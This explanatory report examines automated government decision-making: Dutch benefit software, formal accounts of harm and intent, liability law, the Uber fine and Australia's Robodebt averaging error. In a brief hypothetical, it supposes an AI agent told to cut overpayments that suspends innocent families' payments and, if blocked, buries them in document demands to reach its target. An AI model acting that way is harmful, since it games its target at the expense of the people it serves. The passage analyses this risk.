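# Automated administration without goals: how it can be dangerous, and where tools become agents

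## Automated administration, goals and agents: the basic terms

Automated administration is government work in which software makes, or effectively settles, decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, who pays a fine, or whose tax return an inspector opens. The Social Insurance Bank, the Dutch office that pays child benefit, is a typical case. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how it processes a claim. A municipality registers a birth and passes the data to the bank. The bank's software prepares an application, the parents check it, and in most cases the computer then decides. It did so in 77% of cases in 2014, when the scheme had just under 2 million claimants. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the software had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the case had an international element and the database lacked the necessary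 data. After the decision, the software changes the amount when a child turns 6 or 12 and raises it when a sibling arrives. It also notifies another agency, whose computers start preparing a means-tested supplement.

This software does calculations on records. It doesn't want a family to have the money or to go without it. That can sound reassuring, but whether it should depends on what we mean by "goal", "agent", "intent", "harm" and "danger", which people in this debate often use in several senses at once.

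### Rules, scores and decisions

A decision system is software that turns records about a person into a decision, a score or a recommendation. There are two main kinds.

In a rule-based system, people write out the conditions in advance. For example, if a child is under 18, the system pays the benefit, and if the child has turned 6, it pays the rate for that age. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) point out in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that law already in if/then form is well suited to this. A statute that only lists the interests an official must weigh is much harder to turn into code. The child-benefit software is a quite conventional rule-based system.

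A learned score starts from past cases instead. Suppose the office holds 50,000 old files, each marked "fraud" or "no fraud". A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a statistical model until its outputs match those marks as closely as possible. The finished model takes a new file and returns a number, say 0.83, which the office reads as a probability of fraud. The model relies on correlations in the old files, not on a written list of which facts should count, and it will be wrong about some people however good the data are. The office must also choose a threshold above which a file goes to an investigator. That threshold is a fixed rule, so a single system often combines a learned score with fixed rules.

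A system decides when its output takes effect without any official acting on it, and advises when an official has to act first. The distinction is less clear in practice. In the Dutch student-grant office of the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for every application, but Bovens and Zouridis report that they actually pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. The definition of automated administration therefore has to include software that "effectively settles" a matter.

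Software that only advises officials is not always safer than software that decides. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson (2000), who found most errors where an expert system gave officials only partial support, because the officials relied on it too heavily. Even where officials exercise real judgment, software may have chosen which cases reach them. According to Zouridis and colleagues, computers at the Dutch tax authority decide about 90% of the 11 million returns it receives each year, and fraud-risk rules select the rest for a person to handle.

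### Who decides when the computer decides

Bovens and Zouridis wrote the standard account of how offices came to work like this. They begin with the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has wide discretion over what they get. The officials who once awarded Dutch student grants fit this description. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and they gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

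This office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgment. By 1986, when a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in great detail, form processors had replaced the allocating officers. The form processors typed in what students had written, and the computer decided and printed the result. A person looked at the case only if the student lodged a formal objection. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996 applicants increasingly entered their own data, the system drew on tax and municipal records, and the form processors began to disappear too. The office became a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff build, maintain and link systems, run the production process, or answer questions at a help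 desk.

Traffic fines changed in the same way, but faster. Before 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge could consider the circumstances. Then the legislature moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. Now a camera photographs the number plate, and a computer at a central collection agency issues a fixed fine. Drivers can no longer get the fine reduced by proving that a road sign was missing.

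Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation moves discretion from street-level officials to the people who design the system. System designers, legal policy staff and IT experts decide how a vague statutory term becomes a field in a database, which definition of income to use, and which systems to connect. Each choice then applies to everyone the system covers. The designers of the student-finance software, for example, built their interpretation of the travel-expense rules into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected that interpretation. When a designer misreads the rules, the system gets every case of that type wrong, not just the cases one official handles, and the designer never meets the people concerned.

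The account is explicitly limited to large "decision factories" that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and does not cover teaching, nursing or policing. Its case studies all come from the Netherlands, where detailed administrative law is well suited to coding. Later research has also complicated the account. In a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, reported by Zouridis and colleagues, front-line staff kept some freedom of interpretation, which the system concealed. In their own update, Zouridis and colleagues add data analysts, who search the records for patterns, to the people who hold discretion, and note that ministers and top managers must still formally approve what the engineers propose. They also report that the decision rules in the child-benefit and income-tax systems had become nearly untraceable, although the rules were simple and no machine learning was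 involved. Even IT experts could not isolate them from software that had been extended piece by piece over many years.

The software has no intentions, but the people who design it, commission it and choose its thresholds do, so knowing where they are involved helps in assessing the danger.

### Three things called a "goal"

When someone speaks of "the system's goal", they may mean any of three things, and the child-benefit office can illustrate all of them.

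**Institutional purpose** is what the people who run the office want it to achieve. Here that would be paying eligible families the right amount at tolerable cost while keeping fraud down. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) lists the purposes that commonly lead governments to adopt algorithms: lower costs, greater efficiency, more accurate predictions, more consistent decisions, and the replacement of biased human judgment with something "objective". People hold these purposes, and a tool with no purposes of its own, such as a filing cabinet, can serve them.

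A **training objective** is the quantity that a learning procedure reduces or increases as it builds a model. The bank's rule-based software has none. Suppose the office replaced its fraud tags with a learned score. A common training objective for such a model is a penalty on wrong probabilities. If an old file is marked "fraud" and the model gave fraud a probability of *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. For a file marked "no fraud", the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*). Training changes the model's numbers to lower the average penalty over all the files. After training, this process stops, and the finished model calculates a probability from whatever file it receives. A file that scores 0.83 would get the same score whether or not any investigator was available to act on it.

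A **goal**, in the strict sense, is an outcome that the running system itself chooses actions to bring about. Neither the rules nor the score has one. Suppose the office installs a third system that is instructed to reduce overpayments and can write to families, demand documents and suspend payments. It sends letters and measures total overpayments. If suspensions lower the total faster, it sends fewer letters and suspends more payments. Its behaviour, unlike the score's, depends on what its actions achieve.

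An official could say of all three systems that "the goal is to reduce fraud", but "goal" can mean very different things in each case. The office wants to stop fraud and pay people who qualify. The score reproduces the marks that investigators left on old files, which are only a stand-in for actual fraud. The third system can meet its target by suspending families who did nothing wrong.

Confusing the different senses of "goal" spoils the debate. A critic objects that the software's goal is to cut spending, and a defender replies that the software only does arithmetic. Both may be right, since the critic means the institution's purpose and the defender means the running program. It is also a mistake to infer that a model tries to minimise things once installed just because engineers trained it to minimise a penalty.

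Legal definitions do not settle whether a system pursues goals when it runs. The European Union's AI Act covers systems that work out how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", as quoted in SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, a law firm's summary, explains that a system's objectives can differ from its intended purpose. This separates the system's objectives from the institution's purpose, but the summary also gives optimising a cost function as an example of an explicit objective. A fraud score can therefore have an "objective" in this sense while pursuing nothing when it runs. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, adds that a system's objectives can always be traced back to a human, although some systems develop implicit sub-objectives.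 That claim is about where a goal came from, and a running system can still pursue a goal that a manager typed in.

### Tool, agent, intent, harm, danger

A tool here means a system that computes and reports, or applies fixed steps, without choosing actions to bring about an outcome. An agent chooses actions for their effect on an outcome, and would choose differently if those actions had different effects. The bank's rules and the imagined fraud score are tools, while the overpayment system is an agent. More formal tests of agency exist, but this one is enough to classify the clear cases.

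"Agent" has two other uses in writing about government, which this report does not adopt. In principal-agent theory, an agent is anyone to whom a principal delegates a task. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply that theory to public-sector AI, so they count even a system that flags suspicious claims as an agent. Moral philosophers reserve "moral agent" for someone who can bear responsibility. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that digital systems do not qualify, because operators can alter or delete whatever makes a system respond to penalties. They also doubt that "tool" still fits general-purpose models that call on other digital services without a person in between. Even if both points are right, we can still ask whether a particular system selects actions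 for their effects.

Intent means bringing about an outcome because one aimed at it, either as an end or as a means to something else. Harm means making someone worse off than they would have been under a stated alternative. Philosophers and lawyers have more exact accounts of each, but even on this simple definition, whether someone was harmed can depend on the alternative chosen. A family that wrongly loses its benefit is worse off than it would have been under a correct decision, but it may not be worse off than it would have been under the officials of the 1960s, with their views on cars and sewing.

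Something is dangerous if it can cause serious harm, whether or not anything aims at that harm. Black ice is dangerous in this sense, and so is an office that can stop the income of a hundred thousand households overnight, even if it never does.

### The reassuring argument

People have long argued informally that software without goals must be harmless. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a version from the mathematician Jeremy Kun: "Math isn't human, and so the use of math can't be immoral." Katyal presents this as the traditional argument and rejects it, because the people who build the models are fallible and may miss discrimination in the data.

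*Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) reports a related but more careful argument by Sparks and Jayaram (2022). They hold that automating the work of street-level officials makes citizens less dependent on the intentional and arbitrary will of others, and so deserves support for the same reasons as the rule of law. Their argument is about freedom and equality and does not claim that such systems are safe, but it does treat the absence of a will as a merit, and the example of the student with the car shows why that is appealing.

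None of these writers sets out the full argument about danger. Reconstructed, it runs:

1. The system has no goals.
2. Without goals there is no intent.
3. Without intent there is no danger.

It follows that the system is not dangerous. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step.

The child-benefit software and the fraud score have no goals, provided "goal" means something that the running program pursues. This may not stay true of government software in general. Wuttke and colleagues describe "agentic" systems that act autonomously on goals, such as an assistant that could take a citizen through a housing-subsidy application by retrieving the data, filling in the forms and submitting them.

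Software that has no goals has no intent either, because intent involves aiming at something. But it can still carry out the intent of the people around it, such as a minister who orders a stricter rule because they want fewer claimants.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that there is no danger without intent. Taken literally, this is false, because black ice is dangerous and has no intent. A sensible defender would mean the narrower claim that a system without aims can only make mistakes, which people can find and correct because nothing in the system works to hide them or resist correction. Wuttke and colleagues, who accept that AI systems lack intention, still warn that outputs can depart from what a government wants through biased data, errors in the model or badly defined objectives. Only evidence from real offices, rather than a definition, can show whether such departures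 stay small and whether anyone catches them in time.

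## Whether harm requires intent

The argument that a system without intent poses no danger holds only if serious harm requires someone or something to intend it. Computer scientists have written exact definitions of both harm and intention, partly because lawyers and engineers need to determine when an autonomous car or a medical program has harmed somebody. Those definitions make it possible to test the argument on a single case.

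In a hypothetical case, a mother qualifies for child benefit of €300 a month, but a municipal clerk has typed the wrong country of residence into her child's record. The benefit software refuses her claim because the record does not meet the residence condition. Nobody spots the mistake for a year, so she goes without €3,600.

### Harm compared with what?

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. It needs a default action, meaning the action to compare the real one with:

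harm = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)}

Here *a* is the action the system took, *y* is what followed, *ā* is the default action, and *y\** is an outcome that could have followed from *ā*. *U* is how good an outcome is for the person affected, and the sum runs over every possible *y\**.

If the default is paying the claim, the mother would certainly have had the money, and the harm is €3,600 (counting *U* in euros). If the default is passing the file to an official, and officials catch this sort of error nine times in ten, the expected harm is 0.9 × €3,600 = €3,240. If the default is a country with no child benefit, the harm is zero. The formula has no term for the system's intent. Richens and colleagues allow the system to pursue any objective, or to be unaware of the person's preferences, and they note that the same calculation works for natural events.

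They also show how average results can hide harm. Half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both give an 80% recovery rate, but the second kills some patients who would have recovered without it, about 10% of everyone treated. An office that replaces officials with software and finds the error rate unchanged could be in the same position, because the software may pay some families the officials would have refused and refuse some they would have paid.

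The result of this formula depends heavily on which action is chosen as the default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that, by definition, a system that takes the default action can never do harm. A doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction has clearly harmed the patient, yet following the guidelines is the obvious default. A benefits office could similarly argue that its software did no harm by refusing a claim, because the software always refuses claims with such a record.

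Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse for her than the default and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The law entitles the mother to the benefit, so her default is having it, and the refusal harms her. A neighbour who earns too much to qualify and gets the same letter would also be better off with €3,600, but she isn't entitled to it, so the office has only failed to benefit her. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip, which harms a waiter in the United States, where he can count on tips, but not in European countries where he can't.

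Beckers and colleagues' second condition also deals with a problem that can arise in practice when databases are linked. Suppose the tax office holds the same wrong record and would have blocked the payment if the benefit software had not. If harm only means leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been, the software did her no harm, because she would not have received the money anyway, and each system's error would excuse the other's. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets one hold fixed what actually happened, including the fact that the tax office did not block the payment, and then ask what a correct decision would have changed. On that definition, the refusal caused the loss.

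Reasonable people can still disagree about which default to compare an outcome with. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose software reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but misses an operable tumour. The family compares the patient's death with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the software. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom they quote, thinks harm is such a "Frankensteinian jumble" that we should replace the concept. But these disputes are about what a person could expect, and settling them doesn't require knowing what the software was aiming at.

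### Did anything intend the refusal?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a rough test for intention. Someone intends an outcome of an action if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. The full version needs a list of available actions, the probabilities the agent gives to different ways the world might work, and a utility function that ranks the results.

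*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the earlier definition of intent, which can imply that an agent intends things it doesn't believe it can influence. In the refined version, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed under it too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which he knew would burn. He wouldn't light the fire if he could get the money without it, so he intends to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction is a side-effect.

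The same reasoning applies to the refusal. If the mother would go without the money even after the office approved her claim, an official who wanted her off the rolls would find approval just as good as refusal, which shows that he was aiming at her loss. The software would still refuse, because its output depends on the country field and not on what happens to the mother afterwards. It has no preferences that could make one action as good as another. So the refusal did €3,600 of harm that the software did not intend.

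Agents can also cause harm they do not intend. The previous section described a hypothetical system that could suspend payments to reduce overpayments. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, such a system intends each suspension because suspending payments is its means of lowering the total. Instrumental subgoals are intended for the same reason. But the system does not intend the unpaid rent that follows, because that does not contribute to its target. The most serious harm an agent does may well be a side effect. Lawyers use the category of indirect intent for side effects that were almost certain, but Ward and colleagues deliberately leave it out. They also acknowledge that no theory of intention is generally accepted and that attributing intentions to AI is contentious.

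The people who run the software can be to blame without intending anything either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure the blame for a bad outcome by how much a different choice would have lowered its probability, with a discount if that choice was costly:

blame = [P(outcome | choice made) − P(outcome | alternative)] × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The larger the constant *N*, the less the cost of an alternative reduces blame, and blame is zero if the alternative would not have lowered the probability of harm. Suppose that claims with conflicting records have a 30% chance of being wrongly refused when the software decides alone and a 5% chance when an official checks them. If checking costs 2 units and *N* is 10, the manager who decided against checks has a degree of blame of 0.25 × (10 − 2)/10, or 0.2. A sincere belief that the software was reliable does not excuse the manager.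 Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge a doctor who prescribed a dangerous drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings by the probabilities he would have had if he'd read them.

### Liability without a guilty mind

Courts reach similar results in several ways. The mother's obvious remedy is to object or appeal, and the outcome depends on whether the decision was lawful, not on anyone's state of mind. The Dutch court did not need to find bad intent to reject the student-finance designers' reading of the travel-expense rules.

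To get damages she might have to show negligence, a failure to take the care a reasonable person would. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, describe this as a standard external to the actor, which everyone has to meet whatever they knew or intended. Negligence is an imperfect fit for benefits, since the law in many countries compensates physical injury more readily than lost money. Strict liability makes someone pay for a harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Product liability works like this for goods with a manufacturing defect.

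Indirect discrimination is probably the closest legal match for learned scores. Under EU equality law, a neutral-looking rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The claimant does not have to prove hostility, so the law fits the innocent oversights by model-builders that Katyal describes. Under American constitutional law, by contrast, a person who claims that a government rule denies them equal protection has had to prove a discriminatory purpose since *Washington v. Davis* (1976). A score that works against one group by accident can therefore survive that kind of challenge because the government did not intend the harm.

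Some rules do require a guilty mind. A prosecutor who charges the mother with benefit fraud must usually prove that she was dishonest. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in online-threat cases to show that the defendant understood the effect of the messages. Ayres and Balkin think the best reason for such rules is that they protect freedom, because people who fear punishment for honest errors will keep quiet or give up useful activities along with harmful ones.

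### Risky agents without intentions

Rules of this kind leave a loophole, because if liability depends on a state of mind and software has none, an organisation could escape liability by giving the work to software. Ayres and Balkin, two Yale law professors, want to close this loophole. They call AI programs "agents" in the legal sense of something that acts on another's behalf, so the word also covers tools like the benefit software. They see technology as connecting groups of people, and they think that the people who design and use a program, rather than the program itself, should answer for it.

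They take two techniques from existing law. The first is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, much as tort law treats people who know that a result is substantially certain as if they had wanted it. The second is to replace the mental element with a standard of conduct. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, those who design, maintain and deploy a program would be liable if they failed to act reasonably. Where the law already sets a stricter standard, that standard would stay, so that nobody gets a lighter duty of care by using a program in place of a person.

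Ayres and Balkin's main example is a language model that invents a list of crimes when a user asks what crimes someone has committed. Asking whether the model was malicious makes no sense. They compare it to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a model doesn't research and check a story as a journalist should. The company that trained the model, the one that adapted it and the one that offers it to the public each have duties that fit their role, such as choosing the training material carefully, testing, filtering and warning. In the mother's case, the corresponding parties would be the software supplier, the benefits agency that configured the rules, and the municipality that supplied the record.

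The weak point in the proposal is its account of who needs protecting. Ayres and Balkin say that the usual reason for requiring intent does not apply, because a program has no liberty and the threat of punishment cannot make it more timid. That is true of the program, but the liability falls on programmers, managers and users, who have liberty and can become more timid. This may be acceptable for damages, since negligence already applies to most of what those people do. It would be harder to defend in criminal law, where an engineer could be punished for an unreasonable design, although someone who did the same thing by hand would be guilty only if they meant it. Ayres and Balkin's worked examples are defamation and copyright, and in defamation they keep the ordinary mental-state rules, with some adjustments, for a human user who publishes what a model wrote.

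A reasonableness standard can also leave victims with no remedy. If the agency tested its software properly and the clerk's typing error was one that any sensible check would miss, nobody was negligent, and the mother is still €3,600 short. Kaminski warns in *The Developing Law of AI* that risk regulation "comes with baggage". This is arguably one example, because a regulator who weighs risks against benefits may reasonably accept some errors even though they harm some families.

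Other lawyers doubt that "without intentions" will remain a good description. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite experiments in which autonomous systems kept to their goals and developed their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional for a specific purpose. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and they want developers to design these systems to obey the law. Neither proposal changes much for a program that checks a country field.

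### Uber's automatic suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for decisions its software made without human involvement. According to the authority's statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated them if reviews stayed low. Drivers lost their income through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The case began in 2020 with a complaint from a French human-rights group representing more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the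 case covers decisions made between 2018 and 2022.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and told Reuters that its policies include human review (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It has since appealed, so the findings may be overturned (Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026).

The rule behind the fine is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right depends on how the decision was made, so a driver who committed fraud has the same right as one who didn't, and the software's lack of malice is no defence. The National Law Review advises companies that having a person routinely approve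 whatever the system recommends is unlikely to be an adequate defence.

Article 22 exempts decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises, or that the person has consented to. A benefits office would normally rely on legislation, so a government can lawfully let a computer decide most claims even though a private company is not allowed to suspend its drivers in the same way. The legislation must contain suitable safeguards.

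Fines under the GDPR do require fault. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about a German property company that had kept tenants' data for too long, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities may fine a company only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The fault must be the company's, so nobody has to look for fault in the software. The company answers for anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, and the authority doesn't have to identify the employee responsible or show that the directors knew. It is enough that the company could not have been unaware of what it was doing, even if it never realised that this was illegal. Public bodies may be in an easier position, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether its authorities can fine them at all.

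### What intent does predict

None of this makes intent irrelevant, and a defender of the reassuring view can fall back on two better arguments.

Intent can affect how people assign blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think it reasonable to divert it. They are less willing to approve if the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the one man. The number of deaths is the same, but in the loop case his death is the means of saving the others. If people judge intended harm more harshly, it makes sense that a refusal by an indifferent program seems less sinister than one by an official with a grudge, even if both cost the mother €3,600.

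The better argument is that intended harm is harder to stop, which is a good reason to be more careful with agents than with tools. Someone who intends an outcome will look for another way to get it when the first way fails. The definition by Ward and colleagues captures this, since it depends on which other actions would serve equally well. Once a clerk corrects the country field, the benefit software pays and doesn't look for a missing signature as another reason to refuse. The official with a grudge might, and so might an agent with a target for overpayments. If the agent were forbidden to suspend payments, it could start demanding so many documents that families give up.

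A faulty rule can repeat a harm without anyone or anything trying to, because it gets every matching case wrong. In a scheme as large as the Dutch child benefit, a fault affecting one claim in 200 would hit nearly 10,000 claimants. Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated such a fault for years, raising unlawful welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. The software neither hides nor reveals the fault, and the people in charge may have reasons not to look, for instance if the savings are already in the budget. Intent predicts how hard a harm will be to correct once people try, but it is a poor predictor of how many people the harm will reach before then.

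### The responsibility gap

In "The responsibility gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias concluded from the absence of intent that no one could justly answer for some of the harms machines cause. He argued that we hold people responsible for a machine only so far as they control it, and that control requires being able to predict and influence what it does. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, so blaming either would be unfair, and the machine can't take the blame.

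The argument is weak for rule-based software, because a person wrote each rule and could have reread it. It is stronger for a learned score, because the office that installs one can't say in advance which honest claimants it will flag and may not be able to explain why afterwards. But the office can test the score on old files. If the test shows that the score flags 3% of honest claimants as likely frauds, the office knows roughly how many people it will wrongly accuse, though not who they are. That is enough for blame under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, which depends on how the choice to use the score changed the probability of harm. An office that didn't run the test is in the same position as the doctor who didn't read the warnings.

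Gervais and Nay give a legal answer to the gap. As the law firm Jones Walker summarises their argument, legal personhood is separate from responsibility for conduct, so a court can hold a developer, deployer or user responsible for an AI system's conduct without treating it as a person. This works if there is someone to hold responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. AI agents can act with no identifiable human in that role.

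In government, blame is more often hard to assign because too many people are involved. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of fishermen who together exhaust the fish stocks. If each justifiably believes that the others will overfish anyway, his own restraint would change almost nothing, and his degree of blame is close to zero. The group, treated as a single agent, has a degree of blame close to one, because together they could have saved the fish. The same gap between individual and group blame can appear in administration without any machine learning. The lawyer who interpreted the residence rule, the designer who coded it, the analyst who connected the municipal database and the manager who dropped the manual check could each say that acting differently alone would have changed almost nothing.

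The *Deutsche Wohnen* approach deals with part of the problem by holding the organisation as a whole responsible, without looking for a guilty employee. This can lead to a fine or compensation, but it may not produce an explanation. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide Matthias's gap into several, and separate who is culpable from whether public officials can account to citizens for what their systems did. In the child-benefit office, where even the IT experts could no longer isolate the decision rules, the mother might get her €3,600 back without anyone being able to tell her which rule had led to the refusal.

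## How rule-based benefit systems harmed people

The mother who lost €3,600 is invented, but governments have run systems that made the same kind of mistake on a very large scale. The best documented is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which from 2015 to 2019 demanded repayment of welfare debts from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that heard 115 witnesses, described a process that mostly consisted of comparing two income figures and dividing one of them, in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

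### A data match and a division

Two departments ran the scheme. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law. People on income support told DHS every fortnight what they had earned, and DHS reduced their payment accordingly. Employers separately told the tax office what they had paid each worker over the year.

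DHS had compared these two sets of records for years. Each year, compliance officers investigated the roughly 20,000 mismatches that looked most likely to involve a large overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more exact pay details.

In 2015 the government adopted a plan to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, and it later added five more years. It expected the budget package containing the plan to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Those savings depended on using very few staff, so DHS replaced the officer's enquiries with an online process:

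1. Software compared the employer's figure with what the person had declared.
2. If the two differed, DHS sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
4. Wherever the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, the software recorded an overpayment.
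5. DHS recovered the money from current benefits, through repayment arrangements and debt collectors, or by taking tax refunds. It could also add a 10% penalty.

After pilots in 2015, DHS fully launched the online system in September 2016. It was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, contacting as many people each week as its officers had previously investigated in a year.

### The averaging error

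An invented example shows what went wrong. Suppose a waitress earns $1,300 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then is unemployed for the other 13 because the restaurant closes. The benefit is $600 a fortnight, less half of any income above $100, so she is entitled to nothing while she works and to the full $600 afterwards. She declares everything correctly and receives 13 × $600 = $7,800.

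Her employer reports $16,900 for the year, and the software divides this by 26.

| Per fortnight (invented figures) | Working, 13 fortnights | Unemployed, 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $1,300 | $0 |
| Benefit she was due and received | $0 | $600 |
| Averaged income | $650 | $650 |
| Benefit implied by the average | $325 | $325 |

If *b*(*y*) is the benefit due on a fortnightly income of *y*, the alleged debt is

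debt = Σ [*b*(actual income) − *b*(averaged income)], summed over the fortnights on benefit.

For the waitress this comes to 13 × ($600 − $325) = $3,575, and with a 10% penalty she would have to pay $3,932.50, although she was not overpaid.

By the same averages, she should have received $325 in each fortnight she worked, or $4,225 in total. Applied to the whole year, averaging would show that the government owed her $650. But the calculation leaves out the months when she worked, because she wasn't on benefit then. This is why the errors tend to disadvantage claimants. People claim benefits in the weeks when they earn least, and the annual average overstates their income in those weeks.

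Suppose that another man earned $650 every fortnight, claimed the benefit for 13 of them and declared no income. He really was overpaid by $3,575. His annual total is $16,900, the same as the waitress's, so no calculation based on that total alone can distinguish the two cases, and somebody has to look at the payslips.

Under Australian law, entitlement depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, said the assumption behind Robodebt that many recipients had stable earnings all year "is simply not the case". Government policy had even encouraged uneven earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* describes two schemes, Working Credit and the student Income Bank, that let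 people keep more of their benefits so that they would take irregular casual work.

### Making people disprove their debts

Averaging did the most damage when people didn't answer the letters, and the scheme made this likely. The debts went back as far as five years, and DHS wrote to the postal address or online account it had on file, even if the person had since moved or stopped checking it. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so DHS could have expected its software to average the incomes of most people it wrote to. By 27 January 2017, the software had averaged the incomes of 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

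People who did reply often fared no better. The letter asked them to confirm the employer's name and the amount earned. Many confirmed a figure that was correct for the year, without being warned that DHS would spread it over months when they hadn't worked. Others had no payslips, because the employer had gone out of business or because they had followed the advice on DHS's website to keep them for six months. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

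A witness told a Senate inquiry that the process shifted the onus onto clients "to prove their innocence", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*. The witness pointed out that Centrelink, the service through which DHS paid benefits, had previously satisfied itself that a debt existed before sending a notice. Under the new process, someone could be treated as owing money without any official having found that they did. The notices didn't explain how DHS had calculated the amount, so even a person with good records couldn't easily tell what to dispute.

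*Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2024) reports that the scheme sent letters to more than a million people and raised debts against 433,000, about 2% of Australian adults. By Christmas 2016, newspapers were reporting on families who had received demands they couldn't meet, people who first heard of their debts from a collector, and the suicide of a young man. The Commission concluded that the scheme had "traumatised" people "on the off-chance they might owe money". It also heard evidence that welfare fraud, which ministers kept talking about, was minuscule.

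### The government's own legal advice

In late 2014, before anyone built the system, DSS lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 DHS told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, however, the version drafted for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that DHS would not change how it assessed income. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the plan on 25 March.

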